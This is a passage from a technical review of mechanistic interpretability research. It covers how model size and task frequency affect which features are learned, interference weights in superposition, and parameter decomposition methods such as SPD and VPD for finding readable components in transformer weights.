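*Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) also reports wave patterns in a trained QK matrix, so the structure is not confined to the embedding. In the same paper, grokking, the long delay between memorising and generalising, became weaker as the number of summands rose from two to five, so the delay is not a fixed property of modular addition or of training in general.

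### Why small models lose rare features

Longer training may not be enough if a model is too small. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) distinguish performance that a small model could reach with more data from performance that requires a larger model. This applies the distinction between unformed and absent features to the total loss. They start from scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as models and datasets grow. If these laws continued to hold with unlimited data, a small model would never match some larger ones. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the laws might not hold that far, so they also trained models.

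Huang and colleagues study a toy network that compresses a 1,024-dimensional input into N dimensions, then uses a separate linear decoder for each of 32 tasks. Each task depends on several features of different strengths. They prove that the best network keeps the N features with the highest utility, which is the task's frequency multiplied by the feature's strength.

For example, suppose a common task makes up 95% of the data and a rare one makes up 5%, and each has features with strengths 1, ¼, ⅑, 1/16 and so on. The common task's first five features have utilities of about 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.059 and 0.038, and the rare task's strongest feature has a utility of 0.05. A network with four dimensions uses all of them for the common task, while a network with five also learns the rare one. The four-dimensional network would learn the rare task too if that task's share rose to 8%, because its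 strongest feature would then have a utility of 0.08, higher than the 0.058 of the common task's fourth feature.

The four-dimensional network could represent the rare feature, but doing so would raise its total loss, and more training doesn't change this. Huang and colleagues normally trained the toy networks for 100,000 steps and extended runs at six widths to 1 million. Tasks that didn't fit stayed at about the same loss as a model that always predicts the average, which is strong evidence, though not proof, that their features are absent.

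The theorem determines which space the N dimensions span but not the individual axes. An analyst would therefore have to multiply a decoder by the encoder before reading this network's weights, just as one multiplies Q and K.

The sharp cutoff depends partly on the network being linear. A small transformer has nonlinear parts, so it might use superposition to keep some rare features that this theorem predicts it would lose.

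### Rare tasks in language models

To test the idea in transformers, Huang and colleagues trained five OLMo language models, labelled from 4M to 4B. The smallest has about 7 million parameters and eight layers, while the others have 16 layers, so the models differ in more than width. They mixed invented tasks into ordinary training text. In one, 100 arbitrary words have hidden values from 0 to 99. Given two of these words, the model must predict a label word that shows whether the first value is smaller. In another, it must predict the word whose value is the sum of the two values modulo 100. For each task, they used half of the 10,000 possible pairs for training and half for testing.

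With one example of the comparison task per batch, each training pair would appear about ten times over 50,000 steps. At this frequency, the smaller models' task losses levelled off one by one, while the larger models kept improving. Huang and colleagues found that with roughly 10 to 100 examples per batch, models of all sizes had nearly the same task loss at a given general language loss. At these frequencies, size mainly affected how efficiently the models learned from the data. On modular addition, only the larger models that frequently saw the task showed grokking.

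This is good evidence that raising a task's frequency can compensate for a smaller model, but weaker evidence that the language models could never learn the rare tasks, because they trained for only about 50,000 steps. Huang and colleagues didn't test language models trained on far more data than usual.

The larger models also contained more of the features needed for the tasks. In a model that had learned to compare the words, Huang and colleagues found a single direction in the first layer that encoded their order. Swapping the values along this direction between examples changed the answer as predicted 96% of the time. For addition, they counted the frequencies that accounted for at least twice their expected share of the variation, and summed the counts over all layers. The smallest model has half as many layers as the others, so its total would be lower even if each layer had just as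 many of these frequencies.

Both measurements use activations. A direction that is easy to find by swapping activations may still not be a singular vector of any weight matrix.

### Forgetting between examples

The spacing of examples matters as well as their number. Huang and colleagues kept the overall frequency of the comparison task constant but grouped the examples, so a model saw N of them every N batches. Small gaps made almost no difference, while larger gaps, up to 100 batches, raised the loss on the task.

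They explain this using a single neuron shared by a common task and a rare one. Each example of the rare task turns the neuron slightly towards that task, and each example of the common task turns it back. After G steps on the common task, about e^(−2ηG) of the rare task's progress remains. With a learning rate η of 0.001, a gap of 64 steps leaves 88%, but a gap of 1,280 leaves 8%. A wider network can use different neurons for the two tasks, so it loses less of the rare task's progress between rare examples.

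Gradient measurements from the language models fit this explanation. For the neurons most involved in the comparison task, Huang and colleagues compared the gradient from ordinary text with the direction that would improve performance on the task. The average cosine was 0.10 in the model labelled 20M, with large swings from batch to batch, and close to zero in the 1B model. In the smaller model, training on ordinary text therefore often moved these neurons toward or away from what the task needed, sometimes helping the model learn the task and sometimes undoing what it had learned.

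### Which combinations researchers have measured

Huang and colleagues tested most combinations of width, frequency and training steps in the toy network and in language models. In the toy network, they also varied how many features a task needs. The network could then learn a rare task's strong features before a common task's weak ones, so frequency alone didn't predict the order of learning. Franco and colleagues' toy attention head didn't align with features that were too rare, and it aligned with the others one pair at a time.

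None of these studies measured how weight decay interacts with frequency or width. Nanda and colleagues also tested other regularisation methods, but only on a single task that filled the whole training set. Huang and colleagues did not vary weight decay. The interaction could be large, because weight decay shrinks a feature at every step, while examples of a rare task strengthen it only occasionally. If those examples are 1,280 steps apart, a decay of 0.1% per step removes 72% of what one example added before the next arrives. A decay of 0.003% per step removes only 4%.

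Researchers also know little about how these conditions affect readability, meaning whether a feature can be found in the weights once the model has learned it. In the bilinear image classifiers, weight decay and noise made the eigenvectors clearer with little effect on accuracy. Researchers could test the effect on readability directly by adding a task with known features to the training text of one- and two-layer models, varying the task's frequency, the model's width and the weight decay, and applying the same spectral method to every checkpoint. Comparing the results with the models' answers to new examples would show whether a feature the method didn't find was never learned, had not yet formed at that checkpoint, or was learned but unreadable.

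## Large weights that do nothing or do harm

The virtual weights attached to a feature can mislead even when the model has learned that feature and an analyst has found its exact direction. The residual stream is too narrow for the model to set each of these weights separately, so some of the largest may connect the feature to unrelated things.

### A connection that nobody trained

Suppose a two-dimensional residual stream holds three features: "inside a bracket" at (1, 0), "French text" at (0, 1) and "football report" at (0.6, 0.8). The closing bracket's row of the unembedding is (r₁, r₂), so the virtual weights from the three features to the closing bracket are r₁, r₂ and 0.6r₁ + 0.8r₂. Ideally, being inside a bracket would raise the closing bracket's logit by 2, and the other two features would have no effect on it.

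The row (2, 0) gives weights of 2, 0 and 1.2, so a football report raises the closing bracket's logit by 1.2, although nothing in the training text justifies this. The row (2, −1.5) removes that effect but makes French text lower the logit by 1.5. No row can give 2, 0 and 0, because the first two weights determine the third. The row with the smallest total squared error is (1.64, −0.48), which gives 1.64, −0.48 and 0.6.

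The one-layer model in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* has the same problem on a larger scale. Each possible next token has a row of 256 numbers that determines its direct weights from all 4,096 current tokens.

Training can do little to reduce the total overlap between directions below that of random ones, but it can affect which directions overlap. For d unit vectors in m dimensions, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower limit of d(d − m)/m on the sum of the squared dot products between different vectors. With 4,096 vectors in 256 dimensions, the root-mean-square cosine is at least 0.0605, compared with 0.0625 for random directions.

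Some overlaps help. If football reports did contain more brackets than other texts, the weight of 0.6 would improve the model's predictions. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) makes the general point that when features are correlated, one feature's overlap with another can reinforce the signal instead of adding noise.

### Two definitions of interference

When the features at both ends of a set of weights share dimensions, the weights have to share them too. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call this weight superposition and call the unwanted connections interference weights. Their informal note gives two definitions of interference, and they ask readers to treat its claims with low confidence.

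One definition of interference is the difference between an observed weight and its ideal weight, the weight the model would have if it did not need to compress its features. In the bracket example, the ideal weights are 2, 0 and 0, so the interference is −0.36, −0.48 and 0.6.

By the other definition, a virtual weight is interference if removing it alone doesn't raise the loss. The weight of 1.64 is entirely real by this definition, even though it is smaller than the ideal, because the model would be worse at closing brackets without it.

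The definitions can also disagree about weights that cancel. Suppose two features always occur together and have unwanted weights of 1 and −1 to the same output. Removing either weight would leave the other uncancelled and usually raise the loss. The loss-based definition therefore counts both as real, although both would be zero in an ideal model.

Turner and colleagues use the loss-based definition for their language model, and the rest of this section does too. Under this definition, an interference weight is a virtual weight that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour and exists because features share dimensions. The loss shows only whether a weight is irrelevant or harmful, so we need a separate argument to show that it exists because features share dimensions.

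### Interference in toy models

Elhage and colleagues' toy model of superposition reconstructs a list of feature strengths x as ReLU(WᵀWx + b). Olah and colleagues treat WᵀW as the virtual weights of a simple circuit in which each feature should connect only to itself. In the triangle arrangement, each feature has a weight of 1 to itself and −½ to each of the other two.

When b is zero, these −½ weights are never useful and sometimes do harm. If only one feature is active, removing one of the weights changes nothing, because the ReLU already sets the negative results to zero. If two features are active at strength 1, each is reconstructed at ½, and removing the weight from one to the other restores the second to 1.

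To study many such weights at once, Olah and colleagues trained a model with 100 features in 20 dimensions, each feature active 2% of the time. They stopped training before convergence because the results at that point looked more like the weights of a one-layer language model from earlier work. They also trained a second model from a different random start. The real weights were clearly positive in both models, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In fully trained models, the real weights agreed perfectly. The interference weights were more structured but still did not agree.

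An analyst cannot remove interference weights just by ignoring small weights, because some are similar in size to real ones. In the earlier language model, this was true of a feature for base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits). Olah and colleagues reproduced the overlap with a more complicated toy model, which compresses 128 features into 16 dimensions and has to compute ReLU(Ax − 0.1). The matrix A consists of eight blocks, each with a stated density of 0.1. Only about 205 of its 16,384 entries are therefore non-zero, so almost all the virtual weights should ideally be zero. When the researchers trained the model to convergence, they could not get it to keep all the properties they wanted.

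In another experiment, two sets of 100 features never occurred together. The weights between the two sets varied more than those within each set, and some were very large and negative. This makes sense because overlap between features that never occur together is harmless. A large weight may therefore connect two features precisely because they never interact.

Testing every weight by removing it takes a lot of compute, so Olah and colleagues also tried scores that need less. The simplest are the size of the weight and how often its source and target are active together. Expected attribution multiplies the weight by the source's average activation, counting only inputs on which the target is active. A target-weighted version counts inputs more heavily when the target is strongly active. The scores looked more promising when judged by how much of the total effect on the loss they recovered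 than by how many of the real weights they found.

In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) replicated the more complicated model. They got the same behaviour reliably only when they froze the matrix that compresses the features, so that the model could not rearrange its feature directions during training. They then used gradient descent to learn a score for each virtual weight, so that the model would work well with only its highest-scoring weights, however many were kept. These scores were much better at finding the real weights than the scores that take little compute. Removing the lowest-scoring weights even reduced the model's loss. This is good evidence that interference weights can be harmful as a group, which tests that remove one weight at a time cannot show.

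Compressed sensing, a set of methods for recovering a long list of mostly zero values from a few measurements, might recover the ideal weights from the observed ones if the observed weights were a linear mixture of the ideal ones. Olah and colleagues give an example where they are not. A model has to double two features that share one dimension and point in opposite directions. A single weight of 2 doubles both, whereas adding the two ideal weights would give 4.

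### From 2.9 million to 331 million weights

Turner and colleagues looked for interference weights in a transformer trained on 98 million tokens of real text, drawn from English documents and computer code. They trained it on 1,024-token sequences using Adam without weight decay, and its loss on held-out text was 3.38.

The tokens and logits of such a model have fixed labels, but each MLP neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore described the MLP using a transcoder, an auxiliary network that learns to predict the MLP's output from its input. Their transcoder has 4,096 features, four per neuron. An encoder matrix computes a number for each feature from the residual stream, and the feature is active only if that number exceeds a learned threshold. A decoder matrix then adds up the output directions of the active features. A training penalty keeps most features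 inactive on any given token.

A transcoder describes what a layer computes, while a sparse autoencoder describes only what the layer represents. *Circuit Insights* explains that a transcoder separates the part of a feature's influence that depends on the input from the part that depends only on the weights. Those weights are still learned from data, since the transcoder trained on about 1.64 billion activation vectors, roughly 17 times the number of tokens used to train the transformer. The transcoder doesn't reproduce the layer perfectly, so Turner and colleagues add its error back at every token, which makes the expanded model's outputs exactly the same as the original's.

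They multiplied out six families of matrices. In the table, X holds the vectors of the 4,096 tokens and the 1,024 positions, R is the transcoder's encoder, D is its decoder, and U is the unembedding. Families that involve attention have a separate matrix for each of the four heads.

| Connection | Product | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Token or position to logit | UX | 20,971,520 |
| Token or position to logit, through a head | U(OV)X | 83,886,080 |
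| Token or position to feature | RX | 20,971,520 |
| Token or position to feature, through a head | R(OV)X | 83,886,080 |
| Feature to logit | UD | 16,777,216 |
| Attention score between tokens or positions | XᵀQᵀKX | 104,857,600 |

The total is 331,350,016, more than 100 times the number of parameters in the original model. The expansion gives the model no new abilities, because every matrix in the table still has a rank of at most 256. Training also cannot adjust one of these weights alone, because any change to the original parameters that altered the weight from "IN" to "utions" would alter many others.

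### Effectiveness and helpfulness

A virtual weight's size doesn't show how much it affects the model's predictions. Turner and colleagues measure this effect with a quantity they call effectiveness:

effectiveness(w) = ½ E[Varₚ(a)].

Here a is the list of changes that the weight makes to the logits on a given token, and p is the model's probability for each possible next token. Varₚ(a) is the variance of those changes, with each token weighted by its probability. Variance is suitable because adding the same amount to every logit changes neither the variance nor the model's predictions. E is the average over text. The result approximates, in nats, the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the weight, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

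For a weight w that ends at the logit of a single token j, the formula becomes

effectiveness(w) = ½ w² E[s² pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)],

where s is the strength of the source. If the source is the current token, s is 1 when that token is present and 0 otherwise. Suppose a weight of 3 points to a token with a probability of one in a million, and a weight of 1 points to a token with a probability of 20%. Whenever their sources are present, the larger weight contributes about 0.0000045 nats and the smaller one 0.08. The smaller weight is therefore about 18,000 times as effective.

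Effectiveness has no sign, so it can't distinguish good changes from bad ones. Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when the weight is removed. It is positive for a helpful weight and negative for a harmful one. For a weight that ends at a logit, there is an exact formula. If t is the token that actually came next, then

helpfulness(w) = E[ln(1 − pⱼ(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw·1(j = t)],

where 1(j = t) equals 1 if j was the right token and 0 if it was not. Take the weight of 1 that points to a token with a probability of 20%. Removing it raises the loss by 0.865 when that token comes next and lowers the loss by 0.135 when another does. The weight is therefore helpful only if the token comes next more than 13.5% of the time in such cases. A weight towards a token that never comes next is always harmful, however slightly.

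Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so it takes a lot of text to tell even whether a weight helps or hurts on average. Weights that end at features or attention scores also have no formula that is quick to compute. Turner and colleagues therefore estimated effectiveness for all 331 million weights, but helpfulness mostly for samples of weights, using about a billion tokens.

The researchers say that effectiveness gives much the same results as the earlier scores based on expected attribution. Its advantages are that it accounts for whether a change reaches the output and, for weights that end at features, includes a calculation of what the feature would have done without the weight. This reveals inhibition, where a negative weight keeps a feature switched off. A score that counts only active targets would give such a weight no credit.

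### When the largest weights mislead

The model can correctly complete "ACETYLCHOLINE", the name of a neurotransmitter, by predicting "E" after "IN". Turner and colleagues divided that prediction into contributions from the direct path, attention and the MLP. The direct path gives its highest score to " Mrs", attention to "ely", and the MLP to "ATION". But all three give "E" a fairly high score, so "E" has the highest total.

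The direct path also includes the large weight from "IN" to "utions", even though "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. Every effect of this weight on that text is therefore harmful. However, its effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective weights from "IN", because other contributions make "utions" so unlikely that increasing its logit hardly matters. Sorting the weights from "IN" by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second, and the rest of the top few are also plausible upper-case continuations.

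The softmax helps explain how such a weight can persist through training. When a token does not come next, the gradient of the loss with respect to its logit equals the probability the model gave it. If other parts of the model have made "utions" very unlikely, this gradient is close to zero and does little to correct the weight from "IN".

Turner and colleagues attribute the weight to superposition, arguing that it would have no reason to be large if training could set each virtual weight separately. This is plausible, but low gradients would also preserve a large weight left over from the model's random starting values. Comparing the weight with its value before training would help distinguish these explanations. A bad transcoder can't be the cause, because both ends of the connection are ordinary tokens.

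Large weights are not always misleading. One transcoder feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights point to the East Asian full stop and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters, since the tokenizer splits rarer characters into bytes. Its strongest negative weights suppress pieces of European words, such as " European" and " fran". These large weights are quite helpful, and sorting them by effectiveness hardly changes the list.

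Another feature responds mainly to the ends of words in European languages, especially French. Its largest weights point to tokens in Arabic script, and they are ineffective and harmful. Sorting by effectiveness moves them down the list. Most of the weights near the top are then helpful, but some of the feature's most harmful weights remain among them.

Interference can also hide how a feature detects its input. One feature is active on the newline characters in blocks of declarations, which are common in languages such as Java. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, but these weights overstate how much it depends on position. Positions also influence the feature through attention, and the two influences almost cancel. When one rises by 1, the other falls by about 0.99. Their sum reaches at most about 30% of what the feature needs to become active.

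The weights with the most effect on the newline feature are mainly negative ones from spaces and other whitespace. Attention to pieces of code such as "public" pushes the feature towards activating on both newlines and other whitespace, and the negative weights keep it inactive on everything except newlines. The direct weight from the newline token is small, so an analyst who looked for the feature's strongest positive inputs would miss most of this mechanism.

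These examples suggest that a simple cutoff on size is unlikely to work. For "IN", the virtual weights are roughly normally distributed, and the median is about a third of the largest. Their effectiveness varies by ten orders of magnitude, with a median about 10,000 times smaller than the maximum. But there is no clear gap between effective and ineffective weights, so a cutoff on effectiveness is also partly arbitrary.

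### How many weights the model needs

To test the whole model, Turner and colleagues removed weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on text they hadn't used to calculate effectiveness.

| Weights removed | Weights left | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.070 |

These losses are small compared with the trained model's 4.94-nat improvement over uniform guessing. Removing 70% of the weights loses about 0.2% of that improvement, and removing 85% loses about 1.4%. Removing the smallest weights first did much more damage at every level of removal. Because the test removes many weights together, it is strong evidence that effectiveness identifies weights the model can do without.

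Even with 85% of the virtual weights removed, the description still has about 17 times as many weights as the original model has parameters. When the researchers kept only 1%, which is about as many weights as the original has parameters, the model performed much worse.

Turner and colleagues also estimated helpfulness for a random sample of 7,765 weights. On average, 47.6% were helpful, 12.7% had no effect, and about 40% were harmful. The helpful share is only slightly above the 44% or so expected if the weights with some effect were helpful or harmful at random. They say that tens of percent of the weights remain helpful when they count only statistically clear cases. But with a billion tokens per estimate, a statistically clear effect can still be far too small to matter.

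The positive values in the sample add up to about 13 times as much as the negative ones, so the harmful weights are numerous but mostly weak. In a separate sample of 1,111 weights, chosen to include more of the extremes, the most helpful weight in each family had at least ten times the effect of any harmful one. The weights with the largest effects were all helpful, while those with moderate effects included some helpful and some harmful ones.

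The helpful effects are also concentrated in few weights. The researchers estimate that keeping 2.43% of the weights (about 8 million) would preserve 90% of the total positive helpfulness, and keeping 13.6% (about 45 million) would preserve 99%. They made these estimates by adding up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and removing many together may have a different effect. Still, the 13.6% figure is similar to the pruning result, in which keeping 15% of the weights preserved nearly all of the model's improvement over guessing.

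### Whether the basis is at fault

Removing interference therefore does not leave a small, readable model. Turner and colleagues attribute this to the basis, the set of units between which they measure the weights. They suspect that a better way of scoring individual weights would make little difference, because too many of them are helpful.

Suppose 500 tokens end a word and each should raise the logits of 500 tokens that begin one. Connecting the tokens directly takes 250,000 weights, all of which may be helpful. Adding a unit for "the word has ended" reduces this to 1,000 weights, with 500 into the unit and 500 out of it. Scoring individual weights can't reveal this shorter description, because the scores only help decide which connections between existing units to keep. Turner and colleagues suggest that units for languages or parts of speech might simplify their model in this way.

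They also acknowledge that some of the transcoder's features respond to several unrelated things, and that the four attention heads probably do too. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) calls many transcoder features "neurons in disguise" in its subtitle. If that is true of the one-layer model, the transcoder may have kept more of the neurons' mixed meanings than its larger number of features suggests.

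Nobody has yet shown that a better basis exists for this model, though. Some of what it has learned may not have a short description. Which word endings follow which beginnings depends partly on individual facts about English, and a model that has learned many such facts may need many weights in any basis. The result rules out a simple description in terms of tokens and these transcoder features. That the basis is at fault is a reasonable hypothesis, which could be tested by looking for a basis in which far fewer weights are helpful.

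### More training and other texts

The one-layer model's loss was still falling when training stopped. With more training, some harmful weights might shrink, or the model might learn rarer patterns and create new interference. Turner and colleagues measured effectiveness and helpfulness only at the final checkpoint, so their results can't show which would happen.

The toy models give only limited guidance, but their interference weights became more structured with further training and did not disappear. The language model's residual stream is so narrow that some unwanted weights will remain however long the model trains, though their number and size could still change. Repeating the measurements at several checkpoints and in models of different widths would show how much of the interference comes from limited width and how much from too little training.

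Effectiveness and helpfulness also depend on the text used to measure them. A weight that is irrelevant in English prose and code might matter a lot in an unusual document. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. If that is right, a description without these weights could be easier to read but less useful for predicting those failures. *Circuit Insights* raises a related concern about target-weighted attribution, which depends on the dataset used to calculate it and can differ greatly from the original weights.

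An analyst who has only the weights and the vocabulary can't calculate either measure. Training a second model from a different random start partly solves this problem. The direct weights between tokens have the same labels in both models, so the analyst can compare them without running either model on text. If the toy results carry over, weights that agree are more likely to be real. But agreement doesn't prove that a weight is useful, because two models might develop the same interference, for example if both give similar vectors to "IN" and to tokens that "utions" does follow.

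## Alternatives to spectra: learned decompositions and sparse weights

Turner and colleagues suspect that their description of a tiny language model needs so many virtual weights because it uses the wrong units. Singular vectors could be used instead, but they have to be perpendicular, a matrix can't have more of them than it has dimensions, and the SVD chooses them without any input data. To get around these restrictions, some researchers learn a set of simple pieces that add up to the trained weights, and choose the pieces by their effect on the model's output. Others train models whose weights are mostly zero, hoping that the models' own neurons and axes will be readable.

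### Three pieces where the SVD has two

The triangle of features from Elhage and colleagues' toy model shows what a learned decomposition can gain. The matrix that reads the features out has one row per feature, so it is the sum of three pieces, each containing one row and zeros elsewhere. When only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the other two readings are both −½, and the ReLU sets them to zero. Removing or shrinking the second piece leaves its reading between −½ and 0, so the output doesn't change. The same is true of the third piece. So when one feature is active alone, the output depends on only one piece.

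The SVD splits the same matrix into only two pieces. In one valid split, one piece reads the horizontal axis and the other reads the vertical axis. The second feature lies at (−½, √3/2), so it depends on both pieces. Without the horizontal piece, its output drops from 1 to ¾. Without the vertical piece, its output drops to ¼, and the third feature's output is wrongly ¼ too.

Both kinds of piece have rank one, so each reads the input along one direction and writes along another, but the methods choose them differently. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) compare their method to an SVD with more pieces than the matrix's rank, where each piece groups parts of the matrix that have similar effects later in the model. Those effects include what happens at the ReLU, which the SVD ignores.

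### How parameter decomposition works

Parameter decomposition expresses each weight matrix W of a trained model as a sum of rank-one components u_c v_cᵀ. Component c takes the dot product of the input with v_c and outputs u_c scaled by the result. Many different sets of components add up to W, so the method looks for a set in which only a few components matter on any given input.

To find out which ones matter, researchers train an auxiliary network alongside the components. For every component and token, it predicts a causal importance g between 0 and 1. Each training step multiplies every component by a random number m between its g and 1, runs the model with the altered weights, and measures how much the predictions change. For one matrix, the loss is roughly

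‖W − Σ u_c v_cᵀ‖² + α Σ (g_c)ᵖ + β D,

where D is the KL divergence between the original predictions and those made with Σ m_c u_c v_cᵀ in place of W. The researcher chooses the positive constants α, β and p.

Suppose a component's importance is 0.2, so its multiplier varies between 0.2 and 1. If the predictions stay the same across that range, the middle term pushes the importance towards zero. If low multipliers damage the predictions, D pushes the importance up until those multipliers no longer occur.

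The random multipliers rule out useless decompositions that would be possible if every unimportant component were switched off. For example, a decomposition could have a separate component for every text in the training set, each producing exactly the right output for its own text. With only that text's component switched on, the reconstruction would be perfect, but the decomposition would be a lookup table with no connection to how the model works. The random multipliers partly switch on the components for other texts, which spoils the output.

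Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) introduced this loss in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD). SPD replaced Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), a method from earlier the same year. In APD, each component has a value for every parameter in the network, and the components add up to the original parameters. APD estimates how much each component contributes to the output and keeps only the top few in each batch. For Turner and colleagues' model, 1,000 such components would take 2.9 billion numbers, while a rank-one piece of the model's first MLP matrix takes 1,280. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey also report that APD is sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings a researcher chooses before training.

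The arbitrary split between a head's query and key matrices is less of a problem here than for the SVD. Replacing Q with GQ turns the component uvᵀ into (Gu)vᵀ. If K changes to compensate, the component still reads the same direction, and removing it has the same effect on the model.

### An induction circuit and two facts

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) applied SPD to a two-layer, attention-only transformer with one head per layer. Each training sequence contained a special marker twice, once at a random position and once at the end. The model had to predict the token that followed the first marker, which requires induction.

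Christensen and Smith first had to change how SPD predicts importance. The original version used only the activations at a token's own position, so in "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", it could give both instances of "bank" the same importance, even if only one affects the prediction. They added a small attention layer so that importance could depend on the rest of the sequence.

| Matrix | Components used | Where they mainly matter |
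|---|---|---|
| First-layer query | 1 | token after the first marker |
| First-layer key | 1 | first marker |
| First-layer value | 1 | first marker |
| Second-layer query | 1 | final marker |
| Second-layer key | 1 | token after the first marker |
| Second-layer value | 11 | token after the first marker |

This is the two-step induction circuit that Elhage and colleagues described. The second layer needs more value components because its head copies any of 128 possible tokens, and a single direction can't keep them apart. When Christensen and Smith computed the first-layer query without the position vector, attention to the marker fell from 1.0 to 0.09, which confirms that this step relies on position.

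The components add up to the original weights almost exactly, and using only the important ones changed the predictions by about 0.0001 nats. SPD also needed fewer pieces than an SVD truncation to match the model's output. The match was worse for the first layer's attention patterns, which differed from the original by 0.385 nats, compared with 0.002 in the second layer. This may be harmless, since the training loss covered only the final prediction and most first-layer attention has no effect on it. But the decomposition then describes how the model performs this task and little else that its first layer computes.

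Christensen and Smith also decomposed GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million parameters, using only the sentences "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". They found 96 active components. Two in the first MLP were active only on Bryant's name and one only on "Woods". Suppressing one athlete's directions in the original weights made the model less likely to predict his sport and hardly affected its prediction for the other athlete. After suppression, the model still named Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous athlete in golf.

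Two sentences are very little data for a model of this size. Christensen and Smith point out that the unused components could learn a new, smaller circuit that the original model doesn't contain. To discourage this, they replaced only some of the layers at a time during training, so the components had to work with the model's original layers. The suppression test is stronger evidence because it alters the original weights, but it shows only that the model needs these directions for the two facts. The model may need them for other facts too.

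### A four-layer language model

Bushnaq and colleagues' 2026 paper decomposes a whole language model. With four layers, a residual stream of width 768 and about 67 million parameters, the model is much larger than a very small transformer. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), makes two main changes to SPD. It supplements the random multipliers with multipliers chosen by gradient search to do as much damage as possible within the allowed range, and it penalises components that matter on many tokens. Rank one alone doesn't guarantee a simple component, because two mechanisms that write in the same direction, uv₁ᵀ and uv₂ᵀ, add up to the single rank-one piece u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ even if the model never needs them together.

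VPD had 38,912 components available for the 24 attention and MLP matrices. Only about 10,000 were ever important, with an average of 205 needed per token. The SVD would give 24 × 768 = 18,432 components, so over the whole model VPD didn't need the ability to use more components than dimensions. Its advantage over the SVD was that its components are off most of the time.

How much the loss increases depends on which components stay on. The table's last column gives the point in training at which the original model had the same loss.

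| Components in use | Loss (nats) | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| All, with random multipliers | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Keeping only the important components lowers the model's geometric mean probability for the right token by about a fifth. The decomposition therefore captures most of what the model does but misses much of what it learned in the last 90% of training.

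The adversarial test gave worse results. After 20 steps of searching for harmful multipliers, the predictions differed from the original by 0.83 nats, and after 320 steps they differed by 40 nats. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant components can therefore completely change the output. Bushnaq and colleagues would like more robustness, though they don't know how much is enough. They argue that perfect robustness would be the wrong goal, because an adversary can add up many small interference effects that never combine this way in practice.

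Other tests were more encouraging. Transcoders tend to split a general feature into narrower ones when more features are available, but VPD kept about the same number of active components when Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number available from half to four times the original. They also gave a language model several texts on which a component was important and one on which it wasn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. After they discarded very low importances, VPD's components did about as well as transcoder features.

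In one case study on brackets, the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547 after "< u , v". Removing two MLP components lowers this to 0.046, and the model predicts other closing symbols instead. It can still detect that a bracket is open, but no longer which symbol should close it. These two features would have been difficult to separate with a spectral analysis if they overlapped.

VPD also found mechanisms that span several attention heads, which analysing one head at a time would split up. A query component and a key component, each important on over 96% of tokens, make several heads in the second layer attend to recent tokens. Removing the query component weakened this attention across heads, while removing any other query component had little effect. The layer has a clear previous-token head, but it performs only part of the mechanism.

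Bushnaq and colleagues also edited one component by hand so that the model would complete emoticons with a surprised face. The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects. They chose this task because the model had a few components that seemed to deal only with emoticons.

### Components tied to activation features

VPD evaluates every component by its effect on the final predictions, which becomes difficult in deep models. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) introduces ASPD, which instead trains the components to reproduce the output of the matrix they came from. ASPD also trains a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream. Each autoencoder feature controls one component, which is on when the feature is active and off otherwise. The feature therefore helps to explain the component.

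Cao and colleagues compared ASPD with VPD on one matrix from each of three pretrained models. They used 2 billion tokens per decomposition and allowed an average of 32 active components per token. In a similar odd-one-out test, where guessing would score 0.20, ASPD scored 0.68 on GPT-2 small, 0.62 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.57 on Qwen-3-8B. VPD scored 0.37, 0.20 and 0.22. They then removed the components that most affected a chosen feature, using a separate autoencoder to measure the result. On Qwen-3-8B, removing ASPD components had an effect 6.7 times as concentrated on the chosen feature as removing random components did. For VPD the ratio was 0.9.

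These results suggest that VPD doesn't transfer easily to single matrices in larger models. But the editing test measures effects on activation features, which ASPD uses in training and VPD doesn't, so the test may favor ASPD. ASPD also drops two of VPD's requirements, that the components add up to the original weights and that the output be preserved under any combination of removals. Its components approximate a matrix's behavior on the training text, so they may differ from the matrix on unusual inputs. Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder is a special case of their framework, and ASPD may have more in common with transcoders than with a decomposition of the weights.

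They also decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small into 6,144 components each, eight times as many as a singular value decomposition gives. When the model had to name the person mentioned only once, removing one pair of query and key components from one head largely suppressed the attention pattern that earlier work had linked to the task. This is good causal evidence that the pair helps produce the pattern, though several similar components remain only partly understood.

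### Training with mostly zero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained sparse models on Python code instead of decomposing a finished model. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries of each matrix, including the embedding, and set the rest to zero. They gradually lowered the number of entries they kept. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero.

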